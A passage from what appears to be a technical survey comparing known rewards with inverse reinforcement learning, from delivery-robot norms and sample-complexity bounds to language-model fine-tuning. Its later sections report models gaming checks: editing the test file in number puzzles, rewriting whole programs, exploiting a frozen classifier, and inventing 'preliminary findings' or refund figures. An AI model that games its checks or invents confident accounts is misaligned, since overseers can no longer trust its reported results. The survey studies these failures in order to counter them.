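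The guarantee requires a correct ethical reward, an environment with a finite number of states, and at least one policy that fully satisfies every norm. This last condition rules out situations where every option breaks a norm. The calculation also requires knowing how actions affect the environment, and the method handles only one moral value at a time, such as civility.

Another problem is that the definition of an ethical policy puts every good deed ahead of the task. If the delivery robot earned ethical points for each person it helped, the calculated weight would be high enough to send it across town looking for injured people, however late the parcel was. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive, but say that the guarantee needs it. The designer could instead deduct points for passing an injured person without stopping and give none for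 helping, but the robot might then learn to avoid streets where it could meet an injured person.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue against learning the ethical reward from behaviour alone, because watching people teaches an agent their habits, and this isn't enough for a norm it must never break, such as the rule against stealing. A designer could still apply their calculation to a reward inferred from demonstrations, but the guarantee would then cover the inferred reward, including any mistakes in it.

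### Estimating the weight from behaviour

A designer can infer how much weight to give a norm from demonstrations by assuming a model of how people choose. In the earlier maximum-entropy example, nine in ten couriers stopped, which implied that helping was worth about 6.2 points. Glazier and colleagues build on the same model, keeping the task reward fixed and inferring the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely. The penalties are therefore in the same units as the task reward. They contrast this with Wu and Lin's method, in which the designer has to tune the thresholds and penalties by hand.

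The method still depends on how consistently people choose the better option. If the couriers' temperature were 2 instead of 1, the same nine in ten stopping would imply that helping is worth 8.4 points. Because the task reward is known, the designer can estimate the temperature from choices where no norm is at stake, such as how often couriers take a route one step longer than necessary. If every courier stopped, the estimated value of helping would have no upper limit, whereas if 99 in 100 stopped, it would be about 8.6 points at a temperature of 1.

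In simulated grids, Glazier and colleagues' method recovered the penalties more accurately as the number of demonstrations grew. But each violation lost the demonstrator 50 points and an ordinary move only 4, so the demonstrator would take up to 12 extra moves to avoid a violation. The test is therefore more informative about serious prohibitions than about mild courtesies.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, also tried to imitate how people balance a goal against a rule. Suppose a courier who sees an injured person can drive on, phone for help while driving, or stop. A task policy and a norm policy give these actions the following probabilities:

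| | Drive on | Phone for help | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Norm policy | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Any weighted average of the two policies gives phoning a probability of 1/3 and at least one other action a probability of 1/3 or more, so phoning can never be the single most likely action. Yet psychologists have found that people tend to favour a compromise, such as phoning, in choices like this.

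Glazier and colleagues therefore used a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory. In this model, attention switches at random between the goal and the rule, and the weights determine how often each gets attention. At each moment, every option gains or loses support depending on how it compares with the others on whichever one has attention. Similar options also weaken each other's support. With 55% of attention on the goal and 45% on the rule, the compromise can be the model's most common choice.

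In 100 simulated grids, agents using this model took shorter routes and broke fewer rules than agents using a weighted average. But the model doesn't determine what the weights should be, and Glazier and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They planned experiments with people but had not run them, so their results don't show that the agents make trade-offs as people do. A designer might not want to copy people's choices exactly anyway, since some are inconsistent. Glazier and colleagues suggest also using such a model to predict people's decisions and alert them to possible errors.

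### When people weigh things differently

Two people can agree on what comfort or safety means and still disagree about how much it matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn these two things separately. They first learn a reward for each value from pairs of runs, each labelled with how much better one run is than the other by that value. They then use IRL to infer how much weight each agent gives each value.

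The first stage took 10,000 comparisons per value for simulated firefighters and 7,000 for simulated drivers choosing routes on a map of Shanghai. The firefighters had to balance good professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences, and the method recovered their weights almost exactly. It was less accurate for the drivers. For example, one driver gave fuel no weight, comfort 0.33 and travel time 0.67, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

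The inferred weights still led to nearly the same routes, because the faster roads on this map also tended to save fuel. They could lead to the wrong choice on a map where the fastest road used the most fuel. The results are also a best case, because the algorithm received each agent's complete policy, whereas a designer would have only a sample of trips.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole population. Agents compare runs, and the algorithm sorts the agents into groups with similar weights and learns a policy for each group. With 15 simulated firefighters who shared five sets of weights, it usually found four groups, whose weights predicted about 97% of the agents' preferences. With 28 simulated drivers who shared 14 sets of weights, it found four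 to six groups and predicted about 91% of preferences.

Grouping people matters because an average weight may suit nobody. If half a town wants the delivery robot to make detours of up to 20 steps to help someone and the other half wants none, a limit of 10 steps satisfies neither. A personal assistant could use the weights of its owner's group, but a delivery robot shares the pavement with everyone, so somebody has to decide whose weights it will use. In MORAL, whoever answers the 25 questions makes that choice.

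## Counting demonstrations, environment steps and computation

Published figures for how many "samples" a method needs often count different things. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) uses "sample-efficient" to mean needing fewer environment steps, and explicitly not fewer demonstrations. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the term to mean needing fewer demonstrations. In *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), Torabi, Geiger and colleagues use "high sample complexity" to mean needing many demonstrations and many rounds of learning.

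Mixing these up can throw off a budget by orders of magnitude, because a demonstration might take a person a minute and a simulated step a fraction of a millisecond. The main theoretical results also use different units:

- Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count simulator queries. The learner names any state and action, and gets back the next state and the action an expert would take in the named state.
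- Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, count episodes, which are complete runs with an expert's response at every step.
- Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count complete demonstrations.
- Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count single decisions, so a 20-step demonstration gives them 20 samples.
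- Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, count environment steps.

### Recovering every reward that fits

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Metelli and colleagues ask how many queries a learner needs to find all of them. Every reward that truly fits must have a close match in the learner's set, and every reward in the learner's set must have a close match among those that fit. Two rewards are close if they differ by at most ε for every state, action and step. In the hardest problems, a learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs at least on the order of

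H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries, where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Each part has a reason:

- **SA:** the learner has to test every action in every state.
- **The S in brackets:** each action may lead to any of up to S next states, and the learner has to estimate how likely each one is.
- **1/ε²:** halving the error of an average takes four times as much data.
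- **H³:** a small mistake about where an action leads affects all the later rewards. If actions have the same effects at every step, H³ becomes H².

"On the order of" leaves out the constants. With them, the H² version is

(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

Suppose a robot makes 20 moves on a 5-by-5 grid and can go in four directions. The designer wants every reward accurate to within 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 99% confidence.

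| Calculation | Simulator queries |
|---|---|
| Lower limit, with constants | 57,000 |
| The same formula without constants | 118 million |
| Number proved to be enough | 10.7 billion |

The last figure is for a simple algorithm that tries every action in every state equally often. Metelli and colleagues describe the upper and lower limits as matching "up to logarithmic factors". In this grid, the logarithms and constants together come to a factor of nearly 190,000, so the formulas show how the number of samples grows with the size of a problem but are a poor way to estimate how many a given problem needs.

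None of these figures is a number of demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the queries only teach it where each action leads. A designer who built the simulator already knows this. If moves on her grid always succeed, the learner can learn where they lead by trying each of the 100 combinations of square and direction once. A physical robot, though, can't jump to whichever state it needs to query. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about learning constraints and have their agent explore instead.

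### In what sense IRL is no harder

Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner can jump between states. In one of their settings, it has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it needs about

H⁴SC* log N/ε²

episodes. C* is 1 or more, and it is larger when the records rarely cover the states that matter. Log N reflects how many different rewards the learner has to consider at once. If an expert made the recordings and the designer only needs accuracy in the situations the expert meets, C* is 1 and H⁴ falls to H³.

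Apart from log N, this formula resembles the known one for offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has fixed records and also knows the rewards. Zhao and colleagues mean this similarity when they call IRL "no harder than standard RL". Their claim is about how fast the need for data grows, so a designer who has a sound reward could still lose by inferring it again. On the 25-square grid, log N alone could multiply the number of episodes by 25 or more, and she would still have to train a policy afterwards.

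Their algorithm uses the records to estimate where actions lead and which actions the expert takes, then lowers the inferred reward where there is little data. With high probability, the lowered reward never exceeds the true reward, so a robot trained on it does not seek out places that look good only because nobody recorded them.

In a second setting, the robot explores for itself and an expert responds at every step, either by showing what she would do or by saying whether the robot's action is one she might take. A, the number of actions, then replaces C*. A 20-step episode requires 20 human judgements as well as 20 environment steps, so a designer who treats episodes as simulator time alone will badly underestimate the human effort needed.

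### Demonstrations for cloning and for IRL

Cloning needs no environment steps, so its cost is easier to work out. Foster and colleagues consider an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. If the designer's set of possible policies, Π, includes the expert's, then with probability 1 − δ the clone's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and R is the difference between the best and worst possible total scores. The grid allows 4²⁵ policies, or about 10¹⁵, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 34.7. About 3,200 demonstrations are enough to come within 10% of R with 99% confidence.

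An older analysis had an extra factor of H, which would be 20 here, because it treated each step as a separate chance to go wrong and assumed one mistake could ruin the rest of the run. Foster and colleagues instead look at the probability that a run contains any mistake. A run with a mistake loses at most R, however long it is.

Even 3,200 is far too pessimistic for this grid, because a consistent expert reveals her whole policy once she has visited each of the 25 squares. But people are seldom that consistent. If nine couriers in ten stop for an injured person, the designer has to estimate a probability, and in the worst case the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes 100 times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many.

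These results also apply to the cloned human policy in a KL penalty, but only in situations like the recorded ones.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a comparable result for IRL. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features and that the learner has full access to the decision process except for its reward. If the expert is also softmax-optimal for some such reward and actions have predictable results, the expected KL divergence between the expert's runs and the agent's is about d/(2n) when the number of demonstrations, n, is large. The error bounds in earlier IRL guarantees shrank only as 1/√n.

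Cloning follows the same pattern, where d is how many numbers define the policy. A full policy for the grid has three free probabilities in each of 25 squares, or 75 numbers. A reward might need only three weights, for steps, deliveries and people helped. To reduce the divergence to 0.01, the designer would need about 3,750 demonstrations for cloning and 150 for IRL.

IRL can need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the reward is simpler than the policy. Cloning has the advantage when people follow a simple habit that none of the designer's candidate rewards would produce. IRL also takes more computation, because it has to solve the decision process repeatedly to find out what behaviour each reward leads to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments, so it is still unknown how far the saving in demonstrations carries over to practical problems.

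The word "fast" in the paper's title refers to the 1/n rate at which the divergence and the squared error in the weights fall. The error itself falls as 1/√n, so a designer who wants to halve the error in estimating how much people value helping needs four times as many demonstrations.

With little data, it can help to make the IRL agent more short-sighted. Xu and colleagues show that a discount factor γ below the expert's true one, γ₀, limits how many different policies the learner can fit to the data, which reduces overfitting. Their limit on the loss has two parts. One grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded decisions. The other is the price of short-sightedness:

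(γ₀ − γ)R_max/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

R_max is the largest reward for one step. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second part of the formula is 90R_max and the highest possible total reward is 100R_max, so the formula is too loose to use for choosing γ. Xu and colleagues instead choose it by cross-validation, holding out some demonstrations and checking which value predicts them best. Their experiments on four tasks supported the theory, and a shorter horizon often gave better results sooner.

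### Training a policy inside every reward update

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) attributes IRL's poor sample efficiency partly to its alternation between guessing a reward function and training a policy. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree of paths that splits A ways at each of T junctions and has a reward at the end of just one path. A learner may have to try nearly all Aᵀ paths to find it, or about 1.1 trillion with four branches and 20 junctions. Each new guess at the reward function can put the reward at the end of a different path, so the search starts again.

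An agent with a known reward has to search for the right path only once, though knowing the reward doesn't make that search any easier.

Their remedy is to use the demonstrations a second time, as starting points for practice. The learner first starts where experts were just before the end and learns the last move. It then starts one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It never has to find the whole path by luck. Each stage takes at most about

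T³A² log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε²

environment steps, where F is the set of possible rewards. For 20 steps, four actions and an error of 0.1, this is 12.8 million times the logarithm and an unstated constant. That is still a lot, but it grows with a power of the run's length instead of exponentially.

The drawback is that the learner starts practising only from places where experts go. A delivery robot trained from couriers' positions on the pavement may not know what to do after slipping into the road. The upper bound on the loss grows with T², where T is the number of steps, instead of with T. If the average error per step is 0.01 in both cases, the bound over 20 steps is 4 points with expert starts and 0.2 points with ordinary starts. Swamy and colleagues therefore also mix the two kinds of start.

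They tested the mixture on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and mazes, with 25 demonstrations by trained programs. On four of the five, it found good policies in significantly fewer environment steps than a strong adversarial IRL method. They report learning curves rather than a single speed-up factor, so the exponential saving remains a worst-case result. Using expert starting points half the time worked best for the walking robots, while using them every time worked best in the mazes, where exploring is harder.

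With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the researchers made the tasks harder by replacing some of the robot's actions with random ones. A designer with a similar task should try cloning first, since it needs almost nothing beyond the demonstrations.

Expert starting points require a simulator that can begin from any state. They aren't specific to IRL and came from methods that train on a known reward. A designer with a task reward can also use them if she has demonstrations of the task. Footage of joggers is not enough for a delivery robot, because it doesn't show how to reach the customer's door.

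Another way to save computation is to imitate behaviour without training a reward function, as in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021). In one comparison, this method significantly outperformed an adversarial method after 50,000 steps and took less time to run, although it did no better on one of the simulated robots. However, the designer has no reward function to inspect or reuse.

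### Comparisons on the same task

Two of the studies described earlier tested a known reward and some form of IRL or adversarial imitation on the same tasks, but neither shows how much human data a known reward saves when that reward is missing a norm. In Lu and colleagues' driving tests, both methods used the same recordings. In the BabyAI tests in *GRACE*, the written reward already covered everything the agent had to do, so no norm was missing.

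Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human driving data, so they came closer to measuring a reduction in the data needed. With ten minutes of it, their penalised self-play agent caused slightly fewer collisions than an imitation model trained on 52 days, about 7,500 times as much. Most of the reduction came from the written reward and the simulated practice, since even without human data the agent did better than an imitation model trained on 30 hours. However, the imitation model wasn't an IRL method, and an IRL agent could have practised for billions of steps too.

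A designer can run a better test on her own task. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* describes a method called POfD, which adds a second reward to the known one. The second reward comes from a classifier that tells the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Removing the known reward leaves something close to adversarial imitation. The designer can train both versions on 5, 50 and 500 demonstrations and record the environment steps, task score and number of norm violations each time. She can then compare how many demonstrations and environment steps each version needs to do the task equally well with equally few norm violations.

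### A cost formula

The total cost of either approach is

C = p_D·D + p_E·E + p_G·G + p_W·W

D is hours of human data, E is millions of environment steps, G is hours of computing to train the models, and W is hours of the designer's work. Each p is a price per unit. If the price of a step includes the computing that runs the simulator, G should not include that computing.

Suppose a company wants its delivery robots to leave pedestrians enough room, which comes up constantly in street footage. It could buy existing footage and use it to correct a written reward, or record demonstrations of each task and infer the whole reward from them. *PyRUA-DataFarm* estimates that an hour of demonstrations costs $290. All other prices and quantities are assumed round numbers.

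| | Known reward, once | Known reward, each task | IRL, once | IRL, each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 200 h of footage at $20: $4,000 | – | – | 5 h of demonstrations at $290: $1,450 |
| Environment steps, $1 per million | – | 100 million: $100 | – | 1 billion: $1,000 |
| Computing, $2 per hour | 20 h: $40 | 10 h: $20 | – | 100 h: $200 |
| Designer, $100 per hour | 40 h: $4,000 | 10 h: $1,000 | 20 h: $2,000 | 5 h: $500 |
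| **Total** | **$8,040** | **$1,120** | **$2,000** | **$3,150** |

With a known reward, the designer filters the footage and estimates the human policy once, then audits a separate reward for each task. With IRL, she chooses the features once, but every task needs new demonstrations and about ten times as much training.

For one fixed task, the known reward costs $9,160 and IRL costs $5,150. For ten tasks that share a norm, the known reward costs $19,240 and IRL costs $33,500. The known reward becomes cheaper in total at the third task, because the company can reuse what it learned about pedestrians.

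Wu and Lin's argument covers only the top row. An hour of footage here costs less than one-fourteenth as much as an hour of demonstrations. But for a single task the designer needs 40 times as many hours of footage, so the footage costs more in total.

The turning point moves a long way when the assumptions change, one at a time:

| Change | Known reward is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | 3 tasks |
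| IRL needs twice as much training as a known reward, not ten times | 6 tasks |
| IRL needs only 1 hour of demonstrations for each task after the first | 6 tasks |
| Demonstrations are free, as with public driving data | 11 tasks |
| The norm is rarer and takes 1,000 hours of footage | 11 tasks |
| Each task reward takes 40 hours to write and check, not 10 | never |

The last row matters most to a designer who is unsure of her task reward. At these prices, the known reward permanently loses its advantage once each new reward takes more than about 30 hours of her time. Faster IRL, such as training from expert starting points, moves the turning point less than free demonstrations do, because simulated practice was never the largest cost.

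The formula gives a fair comparison only if both approaches do the task and respect the norm equally well. If the robot crowds pedestrians more often under one approach, the company should add the expected cost of the resulting complaints and injuries to that approach's total.

It also assumes a simulator. A real robot that takes ten actions a second would have to run continuously for about 116 days to take 100 million steps, and for more than three years to take a billion. Without a simulator, the designer would probably have to start from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, which takes no environment steps to train, and limit trial and error to small adjustments.

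## Making the choice for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the model is the policy. The transitions are perfectly predictable, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

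Human-written answers are the demonstrations, and training a model to reproduce them is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Sun and van der Schaar show that this is behavioural cloning. A task reward exists wherever a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or running tests on code.

Suppose a parcel company's chat assistant works out a refund for a customer whose parcel arrived broken. A program can check the amount, but it can't easily check whether the reply was tactful or honest about who broke the parcel. A reward based only on the amount omits these norms, just as the delivery robot's reward omits the injured person.

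The usual way to train for such qualities is to learn a reward from human comparisons. People read two of the model's answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns scores that predict their choices. This differs from a checkable reward, which people write by hand, and from IRL, which uses answers that people write themselves. Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations are less noisy than comparisons and avoid the expense of asking people to compare new answers throughout training.

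### Fine-tuning first, then a checkable reward

Developers commonly fine-tune a model on written answers and then train it on a checkable reward. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers stopped there because every question in the second stage had an unambiguous automatic check. They therefore didn't need a learned reward, whose errors could have dominated the training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single checkable-reward stage that covers maths, code, safety and chat.

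A common algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and correct answers earn 1 point, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

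The second stage adds little when the demonstrations already teach the task. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested models on diagnosing failures in AI training runs. Fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations brought the score on the hard questions to 0.785 out of 1. Adding 60 steps of GRPO produced no detectable gain on familiar kinds of question and a gain of 0.33 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model mostly repeated the same mistake across attempts at a question, so those attempts earned similar rewards and gave GRPO little to learn from.

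In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with four-digit multiplication. A small model fine-tuned on 20,000 correct products got 0.5% of new ones right, while one trained on a checkable reward got 93.8%. The products didn't show how to multiply, and the fine-tuned model had to answer at once. The other model could write out its working first, and training reinforced the working that led to correct answers.

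### When models game the check

A model trained on a check learns to pass the check, sometimes without doing the intended task. This is called *reward hacking*. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises this problem. Every accepted answer earns 1 point, so training maximises the probability of acceptance, and an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as an accepted correct one.

Researchers disagree about whether training causes much reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In the first, training still works when some checks are faulty, and any hacking comes from the original model. Plesner and colleagues found that up to 20% noise in the checks left performance within one point of training without noise. In the second, training amplifies hacking. Khalifa and colleagues found that a trace of hacking in earlier training data was enough to start this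 amplification, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that hacking learned during a company's own training can lead to broader misbehaviour.

The type of error probably explains part of the disagreement. If a check accepts one wrong answer in five at random, a wrong answer earns 0.2 points on average and a correct one earns 1, so the model still gains by being correct. If the check accepts any program that rewrites its own tests, rewriting them always earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer, and may be far easier.

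Developers can make checks harder for the model to access. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes training in which the model has no access to the reference solutions or to some of the checks, and loses points for reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes teams that added a reward learned from human preferences, or used another language model to judge whether an answer followed the intent of the instruction. Adding a learned reward or a judge takes extra memory and computation because a second model must run throughout training.

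### Rewarding answers that are correct and look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to make up for what the check misses. As in adversarial IRL, a classifier, here another language model, learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's latest answers. The reward is

(1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (the classifier's probability that the answer is a demonstration)

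This is the language-model counterpart of a reward correction.

The test of reward hacking used number puzzles. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, write its solution in one file, and return a second file, which contained the test, without changing it. It could cheat by editing the test. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote 15,000 demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. After fine-tuning on these, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) learned to cheat almost all the time when the check was its only reward. With the combined reward, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Fine-tuning alone, or the classifier alone, produced little cheating but hardly improved accuracy.

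Cheating stayed above 96% with or without a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model (β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01). Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty applying token by token, so a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. But the penalties were also very weak. By the formula used earlier for the garden shortcut, 1 point of reward at β = 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰. A much larger β might have prevented the cheating, though in a story-writing test even 0.01 limited how much the model improved.

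Multiplying the two parts of the reward also matters. Suppose the classifier gives honest attempts a probability of 0.5 and cheating attempts a probability of 0.05, and the model solves a fifth of the puzzles when it tries honestly.

| | Average reward if added | Average reward if multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Try honestly | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

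Multiplying the scores from the check and the classifier favours honesty, whereas adding them favours cheating. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, multiplying worked much better on the puzzles and made little difference on a bug-fixing task. Multiplying also saves the designer from choosing a weight between the two scores.

The drawback is that an answer that fails the check earns no reward, however well it respects the norm. If the refund assistant lacks the information to work out the amount, it earns nothing for saying so. An invented figure earns some reward if it happens to be right, so the model does better by guessing. A designer who wants the assistant to admit ignorance has to make the check accept "I don't know" where that is the right answer.

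The demonstrations also contributed to the problem by teaching the model to cheat. Bou and colleagues screened the demonstrations for cheating in their version of the same puzzles, and saw little tampering with the tests. In theory, the model could have kept cheating 10% of the time, because an ideal classifier would not discourage cheating that is as common in the demonstrations as in the model's own answers. The measured rate was lower, at 1%, but a designer shouldn't count on that when she can remove the cheating demonstrations.

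Two other tests used human-written demonstrations:

- **Fixing bugs.** Damani and colleagues had 22,000 fixes by human programmers and a model with 7 billion parameters. The combined reward raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, about as high as the check alone, while keeping the edits about as small as people's. The model trained on the check alone tended to rewrite the whole program, although its instructions told it not to.
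- **Writing stories.** They used 25,000 stories from Reddit and a model with 8 billion parameters. In place of a check, another language model compared each story with a human one. The combined reward raised the share of comparisons won from 2% to 22%. Training on the comparisons alone won slightly more, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

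The bug-fixing result is the most similar of these to the delivery robot's problem. Leaving a colleague's code mostly unchanged is a norm that the tests don't check, and the model learned it from people without losing accuracy.

### Learning the reward from answers alone

IRL infers the whole reward from the answers, without using the check. A theoretical result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives reason to doubt that this can beat fine-tuning. They prove that when actions have predictable results, as they do in text, a standard form of IRL is equivalent to choosing, from the policies its possible rewards can produce, the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Fine-tuning also makes the demonstrations as likely as possible, so if the reward can be as complex as the model, the two methods have the same solution.

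IRL can still do better if the designer restricts the reward to something simpler, or if training falls short of the ideal solution. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write one IRL method as ordinary fine-tuning plus an extra term. For each token, the term squares

log π(token | text) + V(text) − γV(text with the token added)

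V is a learned estimate of how good a text is, and γ is the discount factor. Up to a scale factor, the expression is the reward that the model's choices imply, so the extra term discourages extreme implied rewards. If this term has zero weight, the method is plain fine-tuning.

This version takes relatively little compute because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning, using models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained this way performed slightly better and gave more varied answers when summarising articles and solving school maths problems.

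Larger gains have come from models that reason before answering. The demonstrations usually contain only final answers, and many chains of reasoning could lead to each one. Fine-tuning would have to add up the probabilities of all these chains, which is impractical. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses IRL to avoid this. One model serves as both policy and classifier. The policy reasons and then answers. The classifier reads the expert's answer and the policy's, in no fixed order, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 point when the classifier picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

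Bou and colleagues instead train a separate classifier that reads one answer at a time. Apart from a format requirement, the only reward is the probability the classifier gives to the answer being a demonstration. The table compares both methods with fine-tuning and with a checkable reward. Its first two rows are from Cai and colleagues, and the rest are from Bou and colleagues.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Checkable reward | Learned reward |
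|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 1.5 billion | 131,000 | 40.7% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| General maths | 7 billion | 103,000 | 42.3% | 66.2% | 57.5% |
| Multiplication | 0.6 billion | 20,000 | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Number puzzles in code | 1.7 billion | 15,000 | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 8 billion | 17,938 | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

(The figures for puzzles in code are average rewards as a percentage of the maximum, and a readable but wrong program earns a fifth of a point.)

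The learned reward beat fine-tuning on every task except chemical formulas, where a model could apparently answer well without much reasoning. It did worse than the checkable reward in tests by Cai and colleagues, but about as well or better in tests by Bou and colleagues. On the chemical formulas, it probably has an advantage over the checkable reward because the classifier can score one wrong answer above another, so GRPO can still train the model when all the answers are wrong.

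Damani and colleagues combine the check with a classifier. On multiplication and on puzzles in code, the combination was no better than the check alone. On chemical formulas it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 77.6%, but a classifier of the same size without the check reached 77.3%. The classifier had no norm to add in these tasks, so the results aren't evidence against the combination in tasks where the check misses a norm.

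### What the learned reward costs

For the maths problems, the human data cost the same with either method, because a program needs the correct answers to check a model's answers, and Cai and colleagues' IRL method used those same correct answers as its demonstrations. In the number puzzles, a program can check a solution without a reference answer, so a designer using a known reward would not need the demonstrations. But those demonstrations came from language models, so they are a poor guide to what human work would cost.

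IRL mainly required more computation than training with a checkable reward. Each training step of Cai and colleagues' method took 15% longer on the number puzzles and 32% longer on general maths. The method also needed more steps, because the classifier has to learn to recognise good answers before it can be used to improve the policy. All the reinforcement learning methods needed far more hardware than fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, while fine-tuning ran on eight.

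For their best results, Bou and colleagues needed a classifier much larger than the model it trained. On the puzzles in code, the model scored 71.8% when trained with a classifier its own size, well below the 85.8% it reached with the checkable reward. The 87.8% in the table required a classifier with 32 billion parameters, about 19 times the size of the model. Bou and colleagues also trained for longer with the learned reward than with the checkable one. The designer can discard the classifier after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

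For a task with a reliable check, IRL usually takes more resources to reach a similar result. It makes more sense for tasks without one, such as writing poetry. Cai and colleagues used IRL to train a model on about 40,000 published poems. In comparisons judged by GPT-5, the model's poems beat the published ones 25.0% of the time, up from 5.9% with fine-tuning.

### Gaming a learned reward

Models also exploit flaws in learned rewards. Cai and colleagues' policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one once the classifier had forgotten it. They prevented this by drawing half of the classifier's training examples from the policy's past answers. In Damani and colleagues' story test, a classifier that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, so the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving the classifier short summaries of plot, style and tone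 instead made training more stable. As with the features in IRL for robots, the designer must decide what the reward may depend on.

A reward model that never updates is especially easy to game. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of scientific papers and rewarded it whenever Claude Haiku 4.5, which received no further training, classified its abstract as real. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they instead used a classifier that kept training, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical.

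Continued training doesn't protect against a shared blind spot. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write a plausible abstract from a title alone, using 45,718 pairs of titles and abstracts from grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical scientists who read one real abstract and one generated abstract mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before this training.

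The model had no research results, yet its later abstracts cited "preliminary findings" to motivate their hypotheses. This was acceptable in a task that asked only for plausible abstracts, but it shows the danger of using the method to teach honesty. Scientists who report preliminary findings normally have some, and a classifier given only the abstract cannot detect whether they exist. The reward is therefore higher for writing that resembles an honest report, whether or not it is true. The refund assistant could likewise learn to invent a confident, sympathetic account of how the parcel broke.

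### Skill, style and values

Most of these results measure task skill, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. The story, poem and abstract tests mainly measure style and quality. Damani and colleagues' work on small edits and test tampering comes closer to measuring norms, but neither involves tact or care.

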